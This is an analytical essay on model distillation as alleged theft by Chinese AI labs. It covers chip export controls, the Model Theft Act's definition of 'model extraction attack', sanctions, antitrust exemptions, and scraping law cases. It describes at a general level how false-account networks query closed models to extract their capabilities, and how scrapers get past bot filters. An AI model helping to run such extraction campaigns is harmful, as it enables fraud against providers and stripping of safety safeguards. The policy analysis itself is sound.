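The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China partly to slow the development of powerful AI. Anthropic argues that distillation undermines these controls because it gives Chinese companies another way to close the gap. Anthropic also says that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too. These claims are in tension, because if companies still need the chips, distillation helps them get more from each chip but doesn't replace it.

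Lambert writes in Interconnects that producing good training examples takes a lot of computing power. His own team used millions of hours of processor time on a government supercomputer and other research credits to make data for Olmo 3. A company that buys answers from Claude has Anthropic's computers do the equivalent work, and pays as it goes instead of building a data center. Lambert thinks getting into a banned service is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips. But another company's model can't do the main work of reinforcement learning, because the student model has to generate its own attempts. Those attempts take most of the computing power at that stage. He concludes that limiting chip sales would have much more effect than trying to stop distillation.

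The accusations against Moonshot also suggest that distillation doesn't remove the need for advanced chips. Along with distillation, Kratsios accused the company of training on GB300 servers, which contain some of Nvidia's most advanced chips. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expects the usual six months between its major releases to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. As a rough comparison, Z.AI still hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026 after the trouble with distillation, but a new American rule on overseas data centers could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

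Distillation may have done more to distort opinion about the chip controls. DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.6 million for V3, and many people took this as proof that clever engineering had made the controls pointless. The NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation, but they don't estimate that cost. If it was large, V3 is weaker evidence against the controls than it seemed. If Lambert is right that DeepSeek made little use of Claude, most of the missing cost would have to come from distilling other American models.

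### What would settle it

| Premise | Evidence so far | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale and deception | Strong, though weaker for the agencies' lists and for OpenAI's attribution to Moonshot | An independent auditor's check of a sample of account records |
| Frontier abilities | Good evidence that distillation saves time and money, little that it is the "core" of Chinese development | Training the same model with and without a teacher's answers |
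| Lost safeguards | Consistent in small experiments, untested on the accused companies' products | Harmful requests put to those products, and to the same models before distillation |
| Military or surveillance use | Mostly allegation and possibility | Records that tie a specific system to a distilled model |
| Chip controls | Distillation offsets them in part | An estimate of the computing power that a teacher's answers save |

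The experiment on frontier abilities would be expensive but not difficult to design. A developer would make three copies of one base model. The first would train on worked examples from a leading closed model, the second would train on examples it had produced and checked itself, and the third would go straight to reinforcement learning. All three would then get the same computing budget, and the developer would compare them at the end, since a head start from distillation might disappear during the later training. Ai2 is well placed to do this because it already publishes the data and methods behind Olmo, though it would need permission from the closed model's owner. Training the two weaker copies further until they caught up would also show how much extra computing power they needed, a figure missing from the argument about chip controls.

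## Distillation in sanctions bills and export rules

In 2026, officials and legislators in Washington wrote the AI companies' complaints into memos, advisories and bills. In most of these documents, the drafters accepted that distillation can be legitimate, so they had to distinguish acceptable distillation from the kind they wanted to stop.

The Model Theft Act, a House bill, targets copying by foreign parties. Michael Kratsios signed the April White House memo, NSTM-4, and Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* analyzes the memo and the Model Theft Act together. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) covers the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The bipartisan AI Cyber Defense Act would have NIST write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

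| Date (2026) | Document | Term for the unacceptable kind | Exception for legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 12 | Google's threat report | "Distillation attacks", "model extraction" | Distillation with the owner's permission |
| February 23 | Anthropic's post | "Distillation attacks" | Normal use, which Anthropic identifies by the pattern of requests |
| April 15 | Model Theft Act | "Model extraction attack" | Training that complies with the owner's terms or has the owner's approval |
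| April 23 | NSTM-4 | "Industrial-scale" distillation campaigns, "acts of malicious exploitation" | Distillation "legitimately used" to produce smaller models, often open ones |
| September | NSA, CISA and FBI advisory | "Aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation | Calls the technique itself legitimate and useful |
| October | AI Cyber Defense Act | "Distillation attacks" | Would depend largely on NIST's guidance |

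NSTM-4 and the Model Theft Act make different exceptions for distillation. According to Sokhansanj, Kratsios called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models, so NSTM-4 gives some weight to what the distiller makes. Under the Model Theft Act, only the owner's permission matters. A nonprofit that trained an open model on GPT's answers against OpenAI's terms might be doing something that the White House values and the bill defines as an attack.

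Some writers have since stopped distinguishing legitimate from illicit distillation. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), a Brown University student magazine article that urges Congress to pass the Model Theft Act, defines distillation itself as a process in which a company trains on another model "using false accounts". That definition excludes companies distilling their own models, as Google does to make Flash. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on competition with China is more careful in its recommendations, which refer to "illicit extraction", but its foreword says Beijing is using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap.

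### How the Model Theft Act defines an attack

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) on April 15 with John Moolenaar. Two months later, after the committee vote, Huizenga offered a version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the annual defense bill. Both versions define "model extraction attack" in exactly the same words.

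An attack is the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve" another AI model, where the querying does any one of three things:

1. It gets around "technical, contractual, or other access controls", identity checks or geographic restrictions.
2. It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials.
3. It violates terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model.

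The word "or" joins the three clauses, so breaching a contract is enough. A customer who used a real name and a paid account and bypassed no safeguards could still commit a "model extraction attack" by training on the answers. The third clause applies only if the terms specifically prohibit training, so breaking a company's rules on hate speech would not meet it.

The first clause includes "contractual" access controls, so under the bill a contract can limit access. The Supreme Court left that question open for the CFAA in *Van Buren*. NSTM-4 describes "industrial-scale" campaigns, but the bill sets no minimum scale, so a few hundred answers could qualify.

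The bill lets officials infer the purpose of the queries from all the circumstances, including their volume, pattern and timing, their concentration on particular abilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and any correlation with the development of another model. Anthropic used much the same signs to identify the Chinese campaigns. Under the bill they are only evidence of purpose, and the querying must still meet one of the three clauses. Even so, the bill could treat a test as an attempt to copy if an automatic filter closed a foreign evaluator's account partway through a large benchmark and the evaluator opened another to finish.

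The bill excludes training that complies with the owner's terms or has the owner's express approval, so the owner decides what counts as an attack on its model and can change that by editing its terms. The bill also excludes training under a "permitted exception", which it doesn't define.

The bill's definition of an attack covers only closed models with American owners. Distilling OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss or a Chinese company's model doesn't count, regardless of the license.

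The bill's opening statement describes a different problem from the one in the definition. It warns of foreign parties obtaining a closed model's weights, architecture and similar technical details without permission, none of which a distiller gets. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost, repeats the confusion in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) by describing the targets as foreign entities that illicitly access "technical characteristics" of American models. A legislator who read only that summary would reasonably think the bill was about stolen model files.

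### What would happen to an attacker

The bill would require the government to identify foreign attackers, and would then allow it to cut them off from American goods and money. It wouldn't make distillation a crime.

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the government would have to determine which "entities of concern" had conducted attacks. The introduced bill assigned this to the State Department, while the June text assigns it to Commerce. Commerce would report to Congress 30 days later and update the report annually for three years. The lead department would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of individuals and companies for up to five years.

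A committee of several agencies would vote on whether to add the attackers, and any affiliates they own at least half of, to the Entity List. American companies would then need a license to export to those listed. The president could also block an attacker's property in the United States and prohibit transactions with it under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual legal basis for American sanctions. Anyone who violated the block could face that law's civil and criminal penalties.

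The committee would have to hold the Entity List vote within 210 days, and the vote would cover only attacks that happened after the first assessment was finished. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the committee would be voting on about a month of conduct. Anthropic's February allegations couldn't trigger this vote by themselves, but they could lead to sanctions, which have no such cutoff. The alleged attacks would probably also be too old for the public list, which covers attacks in the past year.

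### Three test cases

| | Chinese lab with false accounts | European university with its own paid account | US startup with its own paid account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets around access controls | Yes | No | No |
| False credentials | Yes | No | No |
| Breaks a ban on training | Yes | Depends on the provider | Depends on the provider |
| "Entity of concern" | Yes, because of where it is | Only if it conducts or attempts an attack | No, unless a country-of-concern parent brings it in |
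| Possible result | Public list, Entity List, sanctions | The same | A closed account or a lawsuit |

The drafters had the Chinese lab in mind, and it meets all three clauses. The bill would also cover its suppliers. A foreign reseller that knowingly sells accounts to people in China, where a provider's terms forbid access, would be a "fraudulent account network provider" even if its customers only want help with code. The bill exempts services that help people in such countries access the internet to express themselves freely.

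The case of a European university is harder to classify. Suppose researchers in Finland collect 5,000 answers to legal questions and use them to fine-tune a small open-weight model as a free legal assistant in Finnish. If the answers come from GPT, the researchers breach OpenAI's terms only if their model competes with OpenAI's, which is debatable. If they use Grok as business customers of SpaceXSI, they need permission to train any AI model on the answers. The same project could therefore be treated as legitimate research or as an attack, depending on the provider.

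The bill could cover the university even though Finland isn't a "country of concern", because the third branch of its definition of "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who conducts or attempts a model extraction attack, wherever they are. Sanctions would be optional, and no administration seems likely to impose them on a Finnish law faculty. But the department "shall" maintain a public list of the attackers identified in the assessment, so a provider that wanted to embarrass the university would have a formal place to complain.

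The American startup could do what the university did and meet the third clause, but it isn't foreign. The bill's phrase "any foreign person or entity" is slightly ambiguous, since "foreign" might not apply to "entity", but the bill's full title refers to "foreign adversaries" and CBO reads it as covering foreign entities. At most, the startup could face a claim for breach of contract.

The startup might have more to fear as a customer of a Chinese lab. If its product runs on an open-weight model and the president later sanctions the model's maker, the startup would have to work out whether it could still pay for support, use the maker's hosting or rely on the model's license. Just Security, which favors sanctions, concedes that these would be hard questions for American companies.

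The bill may not cover distillers who buy records of other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls this route elusive compared with direct attacks. Each clause of the bill's definition concerns "such querying", but the buyer sends no queries, and the customers who did may not have planned to train anything. The House committees also found in their November report that American companies help supply the data that trains Chinese models, and a sanctions bill aimed at foreigners wouldn't stop those companies from selling it.

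### The case for sanctions

Just Security argues that Chinese labs gain a lot from distilling American models and lose little when a provider closes their accounts, since they can open new ones. It concludes that the companies can't change this by themselves, so the government has to make distillation more expensive. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that takes a hard line on China, makes the same point in its endorsement, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), and calls distillation a loophole in the chip controls. It also credits the bill with protecting research that the model owner has approved.

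Just Security defends the bill's extensive reporting requirements and its optional sanctions. Existing sanctions and Entity List decisions often rest on evidence the public never sees, and a published list with annual updates would let Congress and outsiders check the government's claims. Optional sanctions give the president something to bargain with. A lab could avoid them by ending its distillation and giving up its false accounts, whereas automatic sanctions would leave it with less reason to stop.

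I would put more weight on the first point than the second, but the bill's text supports it only partly.

Just Security hopes the reports will show how much each lab's development depends on distillation, which is the main gap in the public evidence. The bill calls for information on attackers' methods and the consequences of successful attacks, but does not mention how the accused labs train their models. Whether Congress received this information would depend on how broadly Commerce interpreted its instructions.

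### Objections

The most common complaint is that private contracts would decide whom federal sanctions target. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (roughly, "Bill raises doubts and may hinder innovation"; 何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarizes the objections of several unnamed experts. They argue that terms of service differ between companies and change often, so the distinction between research and attack would keep changing too. They would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction of a model's abilities.

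This would mean replacing "or" with "and". The Chinese lab with false accounts would still count as an attacker, but the Finnish university would not. The drawback is that a lab could avoid the label by being honest about its identity. If a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary signed up under its real name and happened to get an account, it could distill on a huge scale without committing fraud. It might be better to require a breach of the terms plus either fraud or large scale.

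The experts also object that the bill has too few rules on evidence. As introduced, it sets no standard of proof for the public list and provides no way to challenge a listing. It also forbids the department to publish a company's confidential information without permission, and the companies hold most of the evidence, so a listed lab might never see the account records behind the accusation. This is a practical concern because the September advisory's lists of distilled models contained errors. The experts want a public summary of the evidence for every accusation, which would partly address the problem.

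Other objections concern open models. The bill has no explicit safeguard for open-source development and safety research, which the experts quoted in the Taiwanese report want. Sokhansanj warns that poorly targeted measures could keep legitimate open models out of the market. He also thinks sanctions may work better as punishment or foreign policy than as a way to stop distillation. Just Security cites research suggesting that once a few Chinese labs publish their weights and methods, other labs adopt the extracted abilities, and sanctions on particular companies can't easily reach them.

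Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, is already on the Entity List. The listing may have slowed the company, but did not stop it from developing advanced models. The House committees report that in September 2026 NIST identified Zhipu's newest model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date.

CBO expected the bill to affect "very few" additional people and entities. It estimated the cost at $35 million through 2031, mostly for the work of five full-time employees. With so few staff, the government is unlikely to pursue the Finnish university, and the bill would probably deter less than its supporters hope.

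### Sharing information between competitors

Sokhansanj and Just Security disagree about whether distillation is theft, but both want AI companies to be able to warn each other about it. When Anthropic bans a network of false accounts, the same network can move to OpenAI or Google the same day. The three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but Bloomberg reported in April that they shared little about distillation because they weren't sure what antitrust law allowed.

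A Just Security contributor thinks courts would probably accept narrow exchanges of information, such as the signs of a fraudulent account network, but cautious company lawyers would still want to review each one. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law shouldn't prevent legitimate sharing of information about cybersecurity threats, and Congress passed an exemption the next year. The Law Reform Institute, where the contributor works, has asked the two agencies for a similar statement about distillation.

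In June, Representative Latta of Ohio proposed an exemption for companies that exchange information in good faith, exclusively to reduce certain AI security risks. It appears in a separate text, also called the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), and would not protect price-fixing or boycotts. Querying "designed to distill" a model counts as one of these risks only if it creates a substantial danger, such as help with weapons, or benefits a hostile country such as China. This test is narrower than the Model Theft Act's, and a Finnish legal assistant would not meet it.

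The same text would let companies coordinate to delay or limit the release of AI systems after notifying the government. That is a much broader permission than sharing a list of suspicious accounts, and it should be debated separately. Similar language in the Senate record, published on GovInfo, classifies systematic querying as "unauthorized access". Under *Van Buren*, that phrase generally doesn't cover queries from a valid account, whatever the customer does with the answers.

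### What Congress and the government have done

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Model Theft Act 43 to 0 on April 22, after adopting one amendment from Huizenga by voice vote (*Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). In June, FDD Action (2026) campaigned to add the bill to the 2027 defense authorization act, the annual law that sets military policy, and Huizenga filed an amendment to do so. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments reach the floor, so filing one doesn't guarantee a vote.

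The House passed its version of the defense act in July (House Republicans, 2026), and by mid-October the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The two chambers must agree on a single text, and ASA, a trade association, did not expect a vote on one until after the November elections (*FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). On November 15, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the Model Theft Act.

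Meanwhile, the government has acted on AI and China in several ways, but none of the measures already adopted makes distillation the test.

| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Control on model weights, January 2025 | Exports of the unpublished weights of very large models | Never enforced; removed November 19, 2026 |
| 2026 defense act | Government use of DeepSeek and certain other foreign AI products | Law |
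| Entity List additions | DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies | Approved by a panel in 2025, held back as of June 2026 |
| Directive to Anthropic, June 2026 | Foreign access to two Claude models | Issued |
| Commerce rule, November 2026 | Chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies | In force |
| Model Theft Act | Foreign "model extraction attacks" | Approved in committee |
| Antitrust exemption | Sharing information about AI security risks | Proposed |
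| AI Cyber Defense Act | NIST guidance on distillation attacks | Proposed |

In January 2025 the Biden administration placed a control on the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, as part of a larger rule on AI exports. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and the Commerce Department formally removed the control 18 months later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The control would not have stopped distillation even if it had survived, because a distiller never receives the weights.

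The administration's reluctance to act is clearest in its handling of the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that a panel of agencies approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025. The administration held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Officials' stated case against DeepSeek was that it had supported China's military and intelligence services, so the panel's decision doesn't seem to have depended on distillation.

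Beijing has given the administration reasons for caution. The State Department reportedly told American diplomats on April 24 to warn other governments about distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to China. Martindale reports that in September, China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. According to the House committees, Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. That would hurt the American companies that build on them, including some that Congress wants to protect.

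The directive to Anthropic came closest to controlling queries. On June 12 the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time and so disabled both models for everyone. The directive treated access to a model on Anthropic's own computers as an export. It didn't need a definition of distillation because it applied to foreign users whatever they used the models for.

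The November rule went back to controlling chips. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them, counted across linked data centers, would reach it. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license to continue.

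If a Chinese lab rented 2,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a model, the rule would apply to the chips. It would not stop the lab from sending millions of questions to Claude through false accounts. But the lab would still need chips to train on the answers, so the rule may limit distillation more than any document that mentions distillation by name.

### The precedent of "intrusion software"

Security researchers have already fought over a similar definition. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries on which weapons and dual-use technologies to control. In December 2013, its members tried to restrict sales of spyware to repressive governments by adding controls on the systems, software and technology used to create, operate or deliver "intrusion software", but not on the intrusion software itself. Intrusion software meant software designed to evade monitoring or defeat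 a computer's protections, and then extract data or change how a program runs.

But researchers also write such code to prove that a flaw exists. When the Commerce Department proposed an American version of the control in May 2015, researchers objected that an American who found a flaw in a German company's product might need a license to explain it to that company. Google, which employs people to look for flaws, also objected. Commerce received hundreds of comments, most of them critical, and shelved the proposal. American negotiators then asked the other members to change the control, and in December 2017 the members agreed to exclude technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. Commerce issued its rule in 2021, with a further exception for much legitimate security work.

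The exception that researchers won in the 2017 Wassenaar text covers reporting software flaws, whether or not the software's maker welcomes the report. The Model Theft Act's main exception instead depends on the owner's permission. An equivalent rule in 2017 would have let researchers report flaws in Microsoft's products only when Microsoft agreed. An exception modeled on the Wassenaar text would name the activities to protect, such as noncommercial research or evaluation, and would apply even if a company's terms forbade them.

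The comparison is inexact because Wassenaar's controls can require a license before anyone shares anything, while the Model Theft Act would punish particular foreigners after an assessment. Fewer people would have to ask permission in advance, but the focus on foreigners also makes an exception harder to win. The 2015 proposal threatened American researchers and the large American companies that employed them, and both groups knew how to lobby. The people most likely to fall under the Model Theft Act by accident work at universities and small companies abroad, and the large American AI companies are the ones complaining about distillation.

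## Scraping: research tool, business input or attack

The American companies that complain about distillation built their own models largely from text on other people's websites, usually without asking permission. They scraped much of it with crawlers, programs that request a web page, save a copy, then follow its links to other pages and repeat the process.

Search engines, archives and AI companies all run crawlers, but they use the copies differently. A search engine builds an index and sends readers to the original pages. An archive such as the Wayback Machine keeps dated copies so that people can see what a page used to contain. An AI company trains a model on its copies or looks them up to answer a question, and the person who asked may never visit the site. Owners can also supply their data under license, as Reddit has done with Google and OpenAI, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit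 Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026).

A single Reddit comment can pass through several of these channels. Google displays it in search results under a license. SerpApi scrapes Google's results and sells them through an API. Perplexity, an AI search company, allegedly buys them from SerpApi and uses the comment in an answer.

### What robots.txt does

Website owners use a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. Two lines are enough to tell OpenAI's training crawler to stay off a whole site, one naming GPTBot and the other disallowing every page. The convention dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force published a formal standard for it in 2022.

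Operators who follow the convention program their crawlers to read the file first. But the server doesn't enforce the convention, and will send a page to any crawler that requests one. To block a crawler, the owner needs a restriction that the server enforces, such as a password, a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software) or a rate limit, which caps how many requests one address can make in a given time. Scrapers can get around these too, for example by spreading requests over thousands of addresses to stay under a rate limit.

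The convention worked partly because site owners wanted search engines to visit. AI companies send them far fewer visitors for each page they crawl. In June 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, estimated that Google crawled 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, while OpenAI crawled 1,700 and Anthropic 73,000.

### Who calls it what

The people who call scraping an attack are mostly those who run the servers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reports in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that its bandwidth use rose by 50 percent after January 2024, largely because of bots. It estimates that bots generate 65 percent of its most expensive traffic (The Signpost, 2025). Human readers tend to want the same popular pages, so the Foundation keeps copies of them in data centers around the world. Crawlers also request pages that hardly anyone reads, and the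 main data centers have to supply those.

Volunteer projects and small companies have fewer ways to handle crawler traffic. Drew DeVault, the founder of the code-hosting service SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that fending off AI crawlers took 20 to 100 percent of his working time in any given week. The crawlers ignored robots.txt and came from tens of thousands of IP addresses.

An ordinary denial-of-service attack floods a server to knock it offline. A crawler can have the same effect, but its operator wants the pages and gains nothing if the site fails. "Attack" therefore describes the damage better than the purpose. The label also doesn't imply that copying is wrong. Anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text under its license, and the programmer Willison (2025) sees "really no excuse" for crawling a site that offers its contents as bulk downloads. *Mining the commons*, an academic critique, adds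 that readers' small donations subsidized the AI companies' training. Cloudflare also calls for action against AI crawlers, but it sells the tools that block them.

Publishers and authors are more likely to call scraping theft. Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable and IGN, publishes nearly 2 million articles a year, mostly without a paywall, and earns much of its money from advertising. A reader who gets the substance of a product review from a chatbot doesn't see the ads. According to FlowingData (2025), which quotes the news site 404 Media, Wikipedia's human page views fell by roughly 8 percent from the year before, and the Wikimedia Foundation blamed generative AI and social media.

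"Theft" is a poor legal term for copyright infringement. In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court held that bootleg records were not stolen goods under a federal statute, because someone who infringes a copyright doesn't deprive the owner of the work. But the publishers' complaint doesn't depend on calling scraping theft, since copyright law covers copying that harms the market for the original.

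AI companies answer that their copying is fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much someone copied and the effect on the work's market. The companies' best argument is that a model learns patterns from millions of works and seldom reproduces any of them. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, accepted this argument for Anthropic's training on books, but rejected fair use for the permanent library of pirated copies it had downloaded. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. In the same week as Alsup's ruling, another California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta on the evidence before him, but warned that such training would often be unlawful because it could flood the market with competing works.

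Academics, archivists and journalists describe scraping as a research method. A platform that controls all the data about itself can deny access to anyone whose findings might embarrass it. Outsiders who want to know which political advertisements people see, or whether a site has quietly changed a page, often have to collect the evidence themselves. The case for scraping as research is strongest for small collections of public material. A project described as research can still be harmful. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, an academic's quiz app gathered data on up to 87 million Facebook users, and much of that data reached a political consultancy.

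### From computer crime to digital locks

American companies have tried several legal theories against scrapers since 2017. LinkedIn first used computer-crime law against hiQ Labs, a startup that copied public LinkedIn profiles to help employers predict which workers might quit. LinkedIn told hiQ to stop and blocked it, and hiQ sued. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit applied the gates test from *Van Buren* and doubted that the CFAA covered pages open to everyone, because they have no gate. But hiQ still lost. The trial judge, Edward Chen, found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly through contractors who used fake accounts, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment.

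In 2024, courts ruled against Meta and X on contract claims against Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data. In January, Judge Chen ruled that Meta's terms didn't prohibit Bright Data from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages while logged out. Meta had itself paid Bright Data to scrape shopping sites. In May, Judge Alsup dismissed X's complaint against Bright Data. X's users generally own the copyright in their posts, and Alsup thought X was trying to use state law to create a private copyright system.

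Those defeats probably explain the turn to Section 1201, the copyright provision against circumventing technical protection measures. Because it is part of federal copyright law, it doesn't conflict with that law the way a state contract claim can. It makes circumvention itself an offense, separate from any copying. Congress passed it in 1998, mainly with encrypted DVDs and software in mind.

| Case | Barrier | Latest ruling |
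|---|---|---|
| *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* | robots.txt | Section 1201 claim dismissed December 15, 2025; request to amend it refused three days later |
| *Google v. SerpApi* | SearchGuard | Dismissed July 2026 and again in November, with leave to amend by November 30 |
| *Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity* | SearchGuard | Most Section 1201 claims allowed to proceed, July 2026 |

To win, a plaintiff must show that a measure "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work and that the defendant circumvented it. A measure controls access if people ordinarily need to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work.

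Ziff Davis argued that robots.txt met this definition and that OpenAI had ignored it. Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn. A crawler can disregard the file without using a key or disabling anything. Ziff Davis then alleged that OpenAI had first programmed GPTBot to obey robots.txt and later reconfigured it to get past the file. Judge Stein assumed this was true and still rejected the argument. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, explains that the file has an effect only if the bot's maker chooses to heed it.

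Stein distinguished a 2007 Pennsylvania decision that had treated robots.txt as an access control, because in that case the file actually prevented people from viewing archived pages through the Wayback Machine. Robots.txt can therefore be either a request or a barrier, depending on whether anyone enforces it.

The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* that the decision covers only Section 1201. He considers the question still open for the CFAA and for trespass claims involving computers, though a scraper would certainly cite Stein's comparison.

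Google's SearchGuard filters out bots by sending unfamiliar visitors a small program. The visitor's browser must run it and return information about itself. A person's browser does this unnoticed, but most bots can't. Google launched SearchGuard in January 2025 and alleged that SerpApi soon got past it by disguising automated queries as human ones and sharing one solved challenge among many browsers. Google estimated that SerpApi sent it hundreds of millions of requests a day, according to MediaPost's *Data Scraper Urges Judge To Throw Out Google Lawsuit*.

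Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted that this could amount to circumvention, but dismissed the case for two other reasons, set out in PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026). Many search results contain nothing protected by copyright, and where Google displays a licensed photograph, it hadn't shown that the photograph's owner authorized Google to protect it with SearchGuard. Google rewrote its complaint around licensed content, and she dismissed that version in November. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) stresses that she didn't hold that SerpApi's scraping was lawful.

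Reddit sued over the same filter in New York and had much more success. According to Daring Fireball's *Reddit Files Lawsuit Accusing 'Data Scraper' Companies of Stealing Its Information* (2025), Reddit says it planted a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that the post appeared in Perplexity's results within hours. Reddit (2025) also alleges that Perplexity cited its pages forty times as often after being told to stop. In its *Motion to Dismiss the First Amended Complaint* (2026), Perplexity replies that its product draws on publicly available information.

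The New York court thought public availability wasn't a complete answer. It compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition lock that opens a house for its residents but not for other visitors. It distinguished Google's case because Reddit had described the terms of its agreements, which require Google to protect Reddit's content. It also gave weight to a harm that affects users more than companies, which is that a person who deletes a post about addiction or fertility loses the protection of deleting it if a scraper keeps a copy. Both courts decided only whether the complaints were adequate, so neither has tested the allegations against evidence.

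Together, the rulings favor sites that carry mostly copyrighted writing, have permission to protect it and run a filter instead of relying on robots.txt. Many news sites and social platforms could meet those conditions. SerpApi (2026) presents its win over Google as a victory for everyone who depends on an open internet. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, shares the concern for an open internet and warns that when companies charge AI firms for access, "the rest of us get locked out along the way."

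### If evading a rate limit counts as circumvention

Reddit accuses the scrapers of circumventing technological controls, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025). If a court counted a rate limit as such a control, researchers would be at risk too, because slow collection often leads them to use more than one IP address.

In 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, used a scraping tool to collect 9,615 posts from ten accounts that Twitter (now X) had reinstated. It reported that the posts were hateful and that the company was earning advertising money from them. X sued, mainly for breach of contract, and sought millions of dollars in lost advertising revenue. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit, writing that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. He reasoned that X lost the revenue because of what the report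 said, so it couldn't recover the money as contract damages. X appealed.

If X had limited each address to 100 posts an hour, the group could have used ten addresses to finish in under ten hours instead of four days. If a court treated the extra addresses as circumvention, X would not need to trace its losses to the report, because a companion provision, Section 1203, lets a plaintiff choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. The group would owe between $1.9 million and $24 million if the court counted every post as an act. It also couldn't use California's statute against lawsuits that punish speech, which Breyer applied, because that statute doesn't cover federal claims.

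There are good arguments against this reading. A rate limit doesn't keep anyone from a page, since a patient visitor can read them all, and waiting is hardly a "process" that unlocks a work. Some courts require a link between the circumvention and copyright infringement, which quoting posts in a critical report would rarely provide. Other courts don't, and the New York court declined to choose between the two rules, so a university lawyer asked to approve a scraping project would have to plan for the stricter one. AI researchers have already sought an exemption from Section 1201 for their own testing.

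Researchers can avoid crawlers by recruiting volunteers. New York University's Ad Observatory asked people to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them, along with information about why they saw each one. In Reddit's case, the court held that SearchGuard controls access to content, not what people do with it afterward. That reasoning would probably protect the Ad Observatory's design, because each volunteer is a human user whom the platform has already let in. The drawback is that volunteers aren't a random sample of Facebook's users.

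Facebook stopped much of the project without going to court. In October 2020 it told the researchers to end the collection, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its own tools for studying advertisements. Facebook called the project unauthorized scraping that endangered privacy and cited its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. The agency's acting head of consumer protection wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the agreement did not require the ban and allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

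### The charge of double standards

Critics often answer complaints about distillation by arguing that AI companies trained on other people's work without permission, so they can't call it an attack when distillers train on the companies' work in the same way.

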